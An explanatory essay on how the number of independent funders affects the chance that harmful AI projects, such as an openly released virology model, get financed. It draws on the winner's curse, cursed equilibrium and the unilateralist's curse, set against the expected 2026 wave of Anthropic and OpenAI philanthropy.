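# Does having more independent funders make it likelier that harmful AI projects get financed?

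## Funders, harmful AI projects and the money arriving in 2026

Much of the work on artificial intelligence (AI) outside the big companies depends on funding from foundations, government agencies, private donors or investors. A team can usually ask several of them, and only one has to agree. In 2026 donors and grantmakers have been arguing about the effects of having more funders, because people who made fortunes at AI companies are about to start donating on a very large scale. More donors can fund more good work, but they may also make it more likely that someone funds harmful work.

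Suppose a small group of engineers wants $2 million to train an AI model on virology data and put it online for anyone to download. They hope it will lead to faster vaccines. Fourteen foundations turn them down, mostly because they fear the model would help someone build a weapon. The fifteenth thinks this fear is exaggerated and funds the project, and the model goes online. The same would have happened after forty refusals, because the engineers needed only one foundation to agree.

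A *funder* is any person or body able to pay for a project, such as a foundation, an agency, a private donor or an investor. Funders are *independent* when each decides separately and needs no other funder's consent. A project's *true value* is its benefit to the common good minus its harms. No funder can see this in advance, so each relies on an *estimate*, which equals the true value plus an error. The story doesn't establish who was right, but suppose the virology model's true value is −10, on a scale where zero means no net effect. A foundation with an error of +4 estimates −6 and declines. The fifteenth funder has an error of +13, estimates +3 and pays.

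Under a *one-approval rule*, a project goes ahead if at least one funder says yes. AI grants work this way because each funder is free to spend its own money, though nobody enacted the rule.

A *harmful project* is one whose true value is negative, even if its backers mean well and believe otherwise. Two kinds matter most in AI. A *hazard-spreading project*, such as the virology model, puts dangerous knowledge or tools within reach of more people. A *capability-accelerating project* speeds up the development of more powerful AI. One example is a grant for a training method that needs a third of the usual computing power. The funder might want it for university safety researchers who cannot afford large models, but every AI developer could use it too. People disagree about whether acceleration is harmful. Some consider it harmful because they want time for safety research and for governments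 to adapt, while others think the benefits of advanced AI justify it.

### Money, funders and opinions

Calls for "more funding" can mean more money, more funders or a wider range of opinion among funders, and each would affect the virology model differently.

If the budgets of the same fifteen foundations doubled, the fourteen that thought the model harmful would have no reason to change their minds, since a bigger budget does not turn a negative estimate into a positive one. But it can lower the rating a project needs to get funded. A foundation with more good applications than money might fund only projects it rates at +5 or above, and at that threshold the fifteenth foundation would also have refused the model, which it rated at +3. With twice the money, it may run out of +5 projects and start funding lower-rated ones. Extra money can therefore get a harmful project funded without any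 new funder, provided an existing one already overrates it.

If the same total is divided among thirty foundations, each proposal can get thirty estimates instead of fifteen, and each extra estimate is another chance of a large error in the project's favour. This causes the *unilateralist's curse*, in which a harmful act becomes more likely as more well-meaning actors are able to do it alone.

The new funders' estimates matter more the further they differ from those of existing funders. If the fifteen newcomers hire from the existing foundations and consult the same advisers, they will mostly refuse the same projects. The range of opinion can also widen without a new funder, as when a foundation replaces a cautious grant officer with an enthusiastic one and the highest estimate rises.

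Jack Lewars, founder of Ultra Philanthropy, which advises major donors, compares two possible versions of 2027 with the same total funding but different numbers of funders. In one, Coefficient Giving, the dominant donor to AI safety work, is twice as big. In the other, there are two Coefficient Givings of the present size. Lewars prefers the second, but he tells readers to discount his argument because he has an interest in the answer through his firm, where he also manages the global health fund.

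The comparison isolates the number of decision-makers because total spending is the same in both worlds. It doesn't specify how much their opinions differ. Lewars concedes that new foundations might add little variety if they hire from the same pool of like-minded people. He also concedes that more independent funders could help a harmful project find the one funder who is enthusiastic about it, but he thinks the good that extra funders do outweighs this.

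### Who pays for AI safety work now

AI safety work is research, testing and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. By one 2026 estimate, donors will give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits this year, with $1.2 billion, or three quarters, coming from a single grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, and $400 million from everybody else. The estimate is a rough one from public information, and the Coefficient figure looks high because *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) puts the organisation's spending on all causes at about $1 billion a year. Even if Coefficient gave only half as much to AI safety as estimated, it would still account for 60% of the total.

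Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a way for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, to give away their fortune, and it now also takes money from other donors. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Smaller sources of AI safety money include Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

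In an October 2025 post titled "AI safety and security need more funders", Coefficient acknowledged holding "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money and asked others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Transformer, which covers this concentration, mentions the post in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* and discloses in the article that Coefficient is its primary funder.

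The concentration of funding affects harmful projects differently depending on their cost. Coefficient can nearly veto a $100 million proposal by rejecting it, since all the other donors together have about $400 million for the whole year. A $2 million proposal can go to several other funders, so something like a one-approval rule already holds for small projects.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI fortunes

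Most of the expected new money comes from two companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. It priced them at $83 each on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). At that price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the shares closed their first day at $97.17 and had slipped to $87.64 by 23 November. Together with a private placement, the listing raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That is roughly seventy-five times what donors will give to AI safety nonprofits in all of 2026. A new philanthropist's money can therefore do little to change the overall pace of AI development. The philanthropist's decisions matter more for small projects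 that no investor would fund.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports from the company's filing that each holds about 240 million shares. The pledge therefore covers about 1.34 billion shares, worth about $112 billion at the listing price. Each founder's pledge is worth nearly $16 billion, about twice what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014. If one founder gave a tenth of that to AI safety each year, the annual amount would match the field's entire philanthropic income for 2026.

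The size and timing of these donations are uncertain. A month before the listing, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same promise about a third lower, based on the last private share price. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, and Canelakes reports that the founders have not decided the timing, amounts or recipients. They also cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

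The employees' money should move sooner. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme that matches their pledges of shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each pledged by a newer employee. Canelakes relays estimates from the news site TechCrunch that, at a share price of $95, the employees' pledges are worth $23 billion and the company's match $53 billion. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the stock will go into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts from which a donor recommends grants later. The law sets no minimum annual payout for these accounts, so the money could stay there for years.

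Anthropic has also created a large new funder, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, with a further 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The first 5% was worth about $74 billion on 23 November. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it may make large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts, and has announced no timetable for spending.

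The other fortune belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its holdings in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it made about $41 million in grants that year. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (December 2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and has paid out several hundred million.

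In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known attempt to add all this up. She counted $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees, or $370 billion in total. She assumed the holders would want to spend a tenth each year, which comes to $37 billion annually, or close to $100 billion if the companies doubled in value and the donors gave faster. The later figures give a somewhat larger total of about $430 billion: $112 billion from the founders, $76 billion from employees and matching, $74 billion in the Public Benefit Fund and $167 billion at the OpenAI Foundation. These values rest on share prices from different dates.

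The yearly rate of giving is much less certain than the stock of money. Ransohoff considers 10% conservative, since foundations pay out 5–9% of their assets a year and donor-advised funds 20–25%. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* counters that in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave away only about 1% or 1.5% a year, even with public campaigns for giving. The two figures partly measure different things, because Ransohoff's rates describe money already inside a charitable vehicle, while the founders' shares are still private property. But the OpenAI Foundation's assets are already charitable, and its $1 billion in eight months works out at less than 1% of them a year. The foundation is a young grantmaker and may speed up, but so far its rate looks closer to the contributor's figure than to Ransohoff's.

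Only part of the money will go to AI safety, because donors also care about global health, animal welfare and politics. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a scenario model that its makers say is not a forecast, puts the amount reaching AI safety, strictly defined, at $6.84 billion a year. That would be more than four times the 2026 total.

### How many of the new donors will decide separately

*The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* repeats Ransohoff's call for many more "capital allocators", people who choose where the money goes. More money may not bring more of them. Anthropic's founders could set up seven foundations, share one, or give everything to Coefficient Giving. The last option would add a lot of money but no new funder. Transformer makes the same point about employees, arguing that Coefficient's invitation to correct its blind spots will achieve nothing if they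 let Coefficient decide for them. Lewars hopes for new foundations but expects fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size.

Fifteen funders may be about right for a $100 million project, but that number is far too low for a $2 million one. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic has 5,300 employees. Split among half of them, about 2,650 people, TechCrunch's $23 billion would average nearly $9 million each before the company adds anything. The earliest employees surely have far more than the average. Even so, hundreds of individuals could probably pay for the virology model alone, without a grant officer reviewing the proposal.

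Some recipients turn down certain funders. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. A new foundation named after an AI company's founder might therefore be an additional source of money for only some projects.

The new donors may also think alike. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Transformer describes a field in which many employees of the organisations that monitor AI companies share a worldview with many of the companies' own staff, and it warns of groupthink. Under the one-approval rule, shared views reduce the effect of adding more funders. If Anthropic's founders and employees all overrate the same sort of project, perhaps research that makes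 models safer and more capable at once, the tenth of them to read a proposal adds almost nothing to its chance of being financed, because the first would already have funded it.

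## The winner's curse in auctions

The fifteenth foundation funded the virology model because its estimate was the highest of fifteen. Since the 1970s, economists have studied situations where the highest estimate decides the outcome. They have mostly studied auctions, where overestimating is easier to measure because it costs the winner money.

In a *common-value auction*, the prize is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only an estimate of its value. The usual example is the right to drill for oil under the seabed. The oil will sell at the market price whoever pumps it, and nobody knows how much is there. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) contrasts this with a private-value auction, in which bidders know exactly what the prize is worth to them. Most real auctions are a mixture, since someone may buy a painting both to enjoy it and to resell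 it. A grant proposal is closer to the common-value case, because the virology model does the same good or harm whoever pays for it.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose a tract of seabed is worth $100 million, and each company's geologists are equally likely to estimate $80 million or $120 million. Each company's estimate is right on average. If two companies estimate independently, there is a three in four chance that at least one says $120 million, so the higher estimate averages $110 million. With three companies, the highest estimate averages $115 million. With ten, it is almost always $120 million, because the chance that all ten estimate $80 million is less than one in a thousand. Adding companies makes it more likely that at least one overestimates, even though each is as accurate as before.

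Real estimates can take more than two values. Kagel and Levin use a model in which they fall anywhere within a maximum error ε of the true value, with every size of error equally likely. The highest of n estimates is then too high by an average of

(n − 1)/(n + 1) × ε.

If ε is $20 million, the average excess is $12 million with four bidders, $15 million with seven and $17.5 million with fifteen. Going from fifteen bidders to forty adds only another $1.5 million. If the errors follow a bell curve, which puts no limit on their size, the excess grows without limit as bidders are added, but more and more slowly. By contrast, doubling the spread of the estimates, ε, doubles the excess however many bidders there are.

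The *winner's curse* is the tendency of an auction's winner to have overestimated the prize, because the bidder with the highest estimate wins. The winner can still make a profit, as a company would if it overestimated the value of this tract at $120 million but won it with a bid of $90 million.

### Oil leases and jars of coins

The idea came from the oil industry. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little on their leases in the Gulf of Mexico. The region seemed to have plenty of oil and gas, but by their account the companies' return since 1950 had been lower than a local credit union would have paid. The three, who had begun as physicists according to AAPG Explorer's *bidding science saved*, used a computer to simulate auctions with random estimates.

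The engineers concluded that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Its estimates can therefore be right on average across all the tracts it bids on but too high for the ones it wins. Oren and Williams (1975), in *On Competitive Bidding*, built a mathematical model that supported this conclusion well beyond oil leases. Thaler (1988) quotes the engineers as writing that someone who beats two or three others may feel fine, but someone who wins against 50 should feel "ill."

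Kagel and Levin report that many economists doubted the theory because it required experienced companies to keep making the same expensive mistake. Some suspected that oil companies were publicly warning against overbidding to persuade their rivals to bid less. The auction records were also ambiguous. Early offshore leases lost money on average when seven or more companies had bid, as the winner's curse would predict. But most tracts drew fewer than six bids, so the companies might have lowered their bids correctly for the number of rivals they expected and then faced more.

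Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, studied the winner's curse with 419 MBA students at Boston University. Each of twelve classes held four sealed-bid auctions. The prizes were 800 pennies, 160 nickels, 200 large paper clips with a stated value of four cents each, and 400 small ones at two cents each. Each prize was worth $8.00, but the students did not know this. They wrote down a bid and an estimate of the prize's value, and the closest estimate earned $2. Groups ranged from 4 to 26 bidders, and students were told the size of their own group.

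The students' average estimate was $5.13, which was too low and should have protected them from overpaying. Even so, the average winning bid was $10.01, and the winner lost $2.01 on average. A few very high bids pulled up the average, and in 22 of the 48 auctions the winning bid was less than $8.

The students bid about the same whether they had three rivals or twenty-five. The winning bid rose by roughly 18 cents with each extra bidder because a larger group is more likely to include someone who bids very high. Uncertainty had a bigger effect. Bazerman and Samuelson measured it by asking each student for a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. When the average range was 20% wider, the predicted winning bid was 43% higher, whereas 20% more bidders raised it by only 5%. They treat these figures as only suggestive because extreme bids influenced the results. If funding works similarly,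 fifteen funders judging a poorly understood risk could make a worse mistake than thirty judging a familiar one.

### Bidding as if one had already won

Bidders can protect themselves by *bid shading*, or bidding below their own estimates to allow for the winner's curse. To decide how far below, a bidder assumes its bid has won and works out what the prize is probably worth in that case. If the other bidders are behaving sensibly, winning means their estimates were lower.

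Suppose a company estimates a tract at $120 million, with a maximum error of $20 million, and has no other information about its value. If that estimate is the highest of four, the tract is worth $108 million on average. If it is the highest of seven, the average is $105 million. Bidding these amounts would only break even, so the company should subtract a profit margin. In Kagel and Levin's model, that margin is about $8 million with four bidders and $5 million with seven, so the company should bid about $100 million in both cases. Having more rivals reduces the margin, but it also lowers the tract's expected value if the company wins, and here the two effects on the bid cancel out.

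The company needs to make the correction even when it has little chance of winning, because its bid has no effect unless it wins. Chen, Eden and Wang (2021), in *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents*, show how a bidder who forgets this can lose money, using a game invented by the economist Paul Klemperer. Alice and Bob each have a wallet containing between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only their own amount. An auctioneer sells both wallets together to the higher bidder, who pays the lower bid. Alice has $30. She expects Bob to have $50 on average, so she bids $80. But if Bob reasons the same way, Alice wins only when he has less than $30, and in those cases he has $15 on average. She then gets an average of $45 and pays Bob's bid, which averages $65, for an average loss of $20.

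### Who learns to shade

Bazerman and Samuelson's students could not learn from their mistakes because they got no results until all four auctions were over. Kagel and Levin ran longer series in which bidders started with some cash and saw all the bids, estimates and the true value after every auction. Beginners still lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine, and 40% of them went bankrupt. Fully rational bidders would have made an average of $1.90 per auction over the same nine.

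People who had taken part in an earlier session made an average of $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four, but the same people lost an average of 54 cents per auction in groups of six or seven. They had learned roughly how far below their own estimates to bid in a small group, but with more rivals they bid more aggressively when they should have bid more cautiously. A grantmaker used to a field with a few funders might likewise fail to adjust when there are many.

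Professionals did no better than students in the laboratory. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, recruited executives from local construction companies who averaged more than 20 years in the industry. They bid to supply an item of unknown cost, and the lowest bid won, as it often does in construction. The winner in such an auction tends to be whoever has most underestimated the cost. With four bidders, the executives lost an average of $1.01 per auction and economics students lost 37 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. With seven bidders, the executives raised their bids slightly, which was the right response, but not by enough, and their losses grew. Only about five executives took part, in a single session, so the experiment is weak evidence about how professionals in general compare with students.

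These executives ran successful businesses, and their real contracts differed from the laboratory auctions in ways that helped them. A contractor who has bid too low can sometimes renegotiate or charge for changes to the job. Dyer and Kagel (1996), in *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, partly attribute contractors' escape from the curse to such industry-specific mechanisms. Dyer and colleagues also think the executives had learned rules of thumb for their own market that didn't help in an unfamiliar one.

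Oil companies seem to have learned to shade their bids properly, at least in the federal auctions that Capen and his colleagues worried about. Between 1954 and 1970, about 1,260 unexplored tracts off Texas and Louisiana attracted bids. Production records up to 1991 show roughly what those tracts were worth. After drilling costs, royalties and the winning bid, the average profit in 1982 dollars was $3.75 million per tract where up to six large bidders were in the running, and $3.65 million where there were more. If the companies had ignored the winner's curse, profits should have been much lower on the more contested tracts. Winning reduced a tract's expected value by about $6.1 million on the more contested tracts and $2.7 million on the others, and most large companies bid low enough to allow for this.

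These profit estimates have wide margins of error. They may also overstate how well the companies bid, because high oil prices after 1973 could have led them to pump more oil than anyone expected at the time of sale. Not every company learned to avoid overbidding. Texaco tended to bid more than its tracts were worth, even before accounting for the fact that winning suggests a bidder's estimate was too high.

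*Underbidding for Oil and Gas Tracts* (Martin, Pesendorfer and Shannon, 2022) reports the opposite of a winner's curse among companies bidding for onshore tracts in New Mexico. They systematically bid too little, given what the tracts later produced. Collusion is one possible explanation, so the low bids are not clear evidence that the companies understood the curse.

Even a company that can measure its results may take a long time to act on them. Kagel and Levin point out that staff often change jobs before anyone knows whether their bids made money. A geologist at a major oil company told one of them that its bidding department began to bid less than the geologists' estimates. The company then won very few auctions, so the geologists, who love to drill, raised their estimates. Grant officers who enjoy starting projects could undermine a foundation's caution in the same way.

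### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, explain the winner's curse as one case of a more general mistake. People may correctly predict how often others will take each action but pay too little attention to what those actions reveal about the others' knowledge. In a *cursed equilibrium*, everyone makes this mistake and chooses what looks best to them. A number χ (chi) between 0 and 1 measures the size of the mistake. At 0 people are fully rational, and at 1 they see no connection between what others do and what others know.

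Eyster and Rabin's simplest example is a used car with a fixed price of $1,000. The car is equally likely to be good or a lemon, and only the seller knows which. A good car is worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller, while a lemon is worth nothing to either. Nobody would sell a good car for $1,000, so any car on offer must be a lemon. A fully cursed buyer ignores this, values the car at $1,500 and buys it. A partly cursed buyer values it at $1,500 × χ and buys if χ is above two thirds.

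In auctions with many bidders, this mistake is enough to push the average winning bid above the prize's average value. Eyster and Rabin also apply it to voters, who may forget that their vote matters only when the others are evenly split. Similarly, under the one-approval rule a funder's yes changes the outcome only if every other funder says no.

The theory assumes that people know how others usually behave, which takes experience, but experienced people should also notice that they keep losing money. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, therefore keep the mistake but drop the assumption of accurate predictions. Their method starts with every action available to each player and removes those that would not look best to a cursed player under any belief about what the others might do. It repeats this, allowing only beliefs in which the others choose from the remaining actions.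 The actions that survive every round are the ones a cursed player might take, even with no experience of the game.

In one of their examples, an informed player joins a venture only when conditions are good, which is three quarters of the time. A second player, who cannot observe conditions, must decide whether to join too. The second player gains 1 by joining if the informed player also joins. Joining alone would mean losing 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones, but the informed player stays out only when conditions are bad, so a second player who joins alone always loses 5. The expected value of joining is therefore ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 5 = −½, and the second player should stay out. A cursed player does not connect the other's absence with bad conditions, and so expects to lose the average of 2 when alone. Joining then seems to be worth ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = +¼, so the cursed player joins. A new donor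 would make the same error by assuming that better-informed foundations had all passed on a project by chance.

Cohen and Li note that many of the decisions for which the theory is most useful happen only once, such as acquiring a particular company or auctioning an offshore tract. The people involved therefore have little chance to learn.

### When the prize is a grant

Unlike a bidder in an auction, a funder does not have to outbid anyone. The virology engineers get the sum they asked for if any foundation rates their project highly enough, and otherwise the project goes unfunded. An oil company can allow for the winner's curse by taking a few million dollars off its bid, which is called bid shading. A funder offered a project at a fixed cost can only say yes or no, but it can allow for the curse by requiring a higher estimate of the project's value before it agrees.

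The loss also falls on different people. In a pure common-value auction, an overpayment moves money from the winner to the seller, and the tract produces the same oil whoever wins it. A harmful project makes the world worse off overall. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which gave the unilateralist's curse its name, distinguishes it from the winner's curse because bidders want a prize that is valuable to themselves, while its unilateral actors want to serve the common good. Good intentions do not make a funder's estimate more accurate, and they remove the financial penalty for error. The foundation that backs the virology model spends the same $2 million whether the model speeds up a vaccine or helps someone build a weapon.

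An investor buying a stake in an AI company is more like the oil company, because investors compete on price and lose their own money if they overpay. But they are estimating future profits, and a project can be very profitable for its investors and still harm everybody else. Those investors will not learn from their returns that the project was harmful.

Funders get much weaker feedback on grants than oil companies get on leases. The winner of a federal lease had five years to explore the tract and could then compare the oil it found with the price it had paid. The harm from a grant may take longer to appear and be hard to trace to any one project. A project with a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a disaster will usually look like a success, even if the disaster would be bad enough to make the project a terrible bet. A foundation can also go on making such grants for decades, since harm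 to other people does not shrink its endowment.

Dyer and colleagues expect the winner's curse to be strongest in markets that are new, have high turnover, or have many participants who come and go too irregularly to learn much. AI philanthropy in 2026 closely resembles such a market. Many of the donors from Anthropic's staff will be new to grantmaking, and some may make only a few large grants.

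Seeing what others have decided may help funders. Kagel and Levin found that inexperienced bidders lost less in open auctions, where they could watch rivals drop out as the price rose, than in sealed-bid ones. The fifteenth foundation is much like a bidder in a sealed-bid auction unless it learns that fourteen others have turned down the virology model.

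## The unilateralist's curse when any one funder can say yes

The number of funders affects whether a harmful project happens at all, whereas the number of bidders in an auction affects how much the winner overpays. Bostrom and colleagues used a short model to calculate the size of this effect. They had scientists, governments and journalists in mind, but the model applies equally to funders.

### The chance that someone says yes

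In a simple model, N funders consider the same project, and each says yes if it estimates the project's value to be above zero. The errors in their estimates follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so the funders are right on average and about two thirds of the errors lie between −1 and +1. The errors are independent, so knowing one funder's error doesn't help predict another's.

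Suppose the project's true value is −1. A funder approves it by mistake only if its error is above +1, and the chance of that, p, is 15.9%. The funder declines the other 84.1% of the time. Two funders both decline 84.1% × 84.1% = 70.8% of the time, which leaves a 29.2% chance that at least one says yes. With N funders, the chance of a *false approval*, in which somebody backs a harmful project, is

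1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each funder judges the project correctly 84.1% of the time, the chance of at least one false approval is 49.9% with four funders, 57.8% with five and 92.5% with fifteen. The chance first passes 50% with five funders, although Bostrom and colleagues write that four are enough.

The virology model had a true value of −10. If foundations' errors on that scale have a standard deviation of 10, that value corresponds to −1 here, and there was a 92.5% chance that at least one of the fifteen foundations would say yes. Under the same assumption, a single funder would overestimate by 13 or more, as the fifteenth foundation did, about one time in ten.

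These figures assume that funders pay for anything they rate above zero. If all fifteen foundations are short of money and fund only projects they rate at +5 or above, each has a 6.7% chance of approving the virology model, and the chance that at least one approves it is 65%. If the same fifteen then received enough money to lower their bar back to zero, that chance would rise to 92.5%.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), includes a proof that the chance of a false approval keeps rising towards 100% as funders join, unless the project is so bad that no funder could overestimate it enough to approve it. If nobody overestimates by more than 4, well-meaning funders will never approve a project worth −5, however many funders there are. Real errors may have such a limit, although errors drawn from a bell curve do not. For example,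 charitable foundations would probably never fund an openly advertised plan to build a biological weapon, no matter how many foundations there were.

### How the effect varies with the harm

The same formula gives the chance of a false approval for projects of different true values:

| True value | 1 funder | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.9% | 29.2% | 49.9% | 57.8% | 82.2% | 92.5% | 99.4% |
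| −2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 8.8% | 10.9% | 20.6% | 29.2% | 49.9% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

Going from one funder to fifteen raises the chance of approval by 77 percentage points for a project worth −1, 27 points at −2 and only 2 points at −3. The absolute increase is largest for moderately harmful projects, because a single funder would already approve a barely harmful project, worth −0.1, 46% of the time, and funders rarely mistake a very harmful project for a good one. But the worst projects see the largest proportional increase, with fifteen funders about fifteen times as likely as one to approve a project worth −3.

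The effect of adding funders also depends on how many there already are. Going from fifteen to thirty raises the chance that a project at −1 gets funded by only 7 points, because it would almost certainly have found a backer already, but raises the chance for a project at −2 by 21 points. In a field that already has many funders, new ones mainly increase the risk from projects that most existing funders can clearly see are bad.

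The true values in the table measure harm relative to the size of funders' errors. A project that could start a pandemic might be at −1 if estimates of its value vary widely, while a mildly wasteful conference might be at −3 because everyone can see the waste. Better judgment can therefore prevent as many false approvals as having fewer funders. If fifteen funders halved their errors, a project at −1 would move to −2, and the chance of a false approval would fall from 92.5% to 29.2%. Cutting the number of funders would achieve the same reduction only if thirteen of the fifteen were removed.

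Good projects benefit from the same rule. With five funders, a project worth +1 goes unfunded only if all five underrate it enough to say no, which happens in about one in ten thousand cases.

### The argument in six premises

The case for expecting more harmful projects when there are more funders rests on these premises:

1. Some of the projects that seek funding are harmful.
2. Funders make errors, and some errors are large enough to make a harmful project look good.
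3. One funder's yes is enough for a project to go ahead.
4. Funders' errors are at least partly independent.
5. Each funder acts on its own estimate.
6. Nobody undoes the harm afterwards.

If the first five are true, each new funder makes a false approval more likely. The sixth makes the damage last.

The funders in the model all want to serve the common good and disagree only about which projects do, so the argument doesn't depend on greed. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the American magazine *The Progressive*. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. The magazine's staff pieced the mechanism together and published it. They argued that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries get the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues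 think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

The curse does not require funders to be biased towards saying yes either. If they were all too optimistic by 1 point on average, a project worth −1 would look neutral to the typical funder, and a lone funder would approve it half the time. The 2013 paper treats such optimism as a separate problem from the curse. If they were all too pessimistic by 1 point, the same project would look like −2 to the typical funder. A lone funder would approve it only 2.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of fifteen would approve it is still 29.2%. General pessimism lowers the risk, but the risk still grows as funders join. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse could sometimes usefully offset excessive pessimism, though they suspect such cases are rare.

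The premises that funders' errors are independent and that each funder acts on its own estimate are easier to dispute. Fifteen funders who always make the same error are no more likely to approve a harmful project than one funder. Funders who know about the curse could also require a higher estimate of a project's value before agreeing to fund it.

If the third premise were reversed, so that any one funder could block a project, more good projects would go unfunded. With fifteen funders each holding a veto, there would be a 92.5% chance that at least one would veto a project worth +1. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the same curse and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

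The curse is milder when people can reverse an action, but it does not disappear. They may spend a lot on undoing it, notice the damage only after it has happened, or keep working against each other. Two foundations that disagree about an AI law, for example, could spend heavily on opposing campaigns that cancel each other out. It may not help much if the person who acted later changes their mind. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat at first told nobody that splitting uranium might produce a chain reaction and a bomb. When war broke out in 1939, he feared that Germany was working on one and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, which continued without him.

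### The same funders under majority rule

Larger groups often make better decisions. The best-known argument for this is the *jury theorem*, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a group voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Members vote independently, and each has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. A majority is then more likely to be right the larger the group, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. The theorem compares groups with odd numbers of members, to avoid ties.

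The model's funders meet these conditions. Each has an 84.1% chance of being right about a project worth −1. If the project needed a majority, the chance of wrongly approving it would fall from 15.9% with one funder to 6.8% with three, 3.1% with five and less than 0.1% with fifteen. If one approval were enough, the same fifteen funders would approve it 92.5% of the time.

A majority vote follows the middle estimate, which tends to settle close to the true value as the group grows. The one-approval rule follows the highest estimate, which tends to rise further above the true value as the group grows. When fifteen funders assess a project worth −1, their highest estimate averages about +0.7, while the average of their estimates is positive in fewer than one in ten thousand cases. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the "obverse" of Condorcet's jury theorem. They describe the theorem in terms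 of the group's average estimate, whereas Condorcet's result is about votes, but the contrast holds either way.

Real groups do less well than the theorem predicts. People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore rejects the idea that very large groups become infallible. When a question is misleading enough that each person is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters can make the majority more likely to be wrong.

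Shared errors make a majority less reliable because extra votes bring less new information. But under the one-approval rule, shared errors reduce the effect of adding funders.

### Thomas Austin's rabbits

Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical example of harm is the arrival of wild rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in Victoria, wanted rabbits to hunt and asked his family in England to send some. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". A ship brought 24 to Melbourne on Christmas Day 1859. Three years later there were thousands, and in 1865 Austin told a newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his estate. Rabbits spread across the country at about 100 kilometres a year, the fastest colonisation by an introduced mammal on record.

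Genetic evidence supports the story that one man's order started Australia's rabbit invasion. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, compared DNA from 187 rabbits. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to one genetic group that covered thousands of kilometres. Their closest British relatives came from the south-west of England, where Austin's family had caught the rabbits. In *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* (2022), a University of Cambridge press release, Alves says that "the actions of just one person, or a few people" can devastate an environment.

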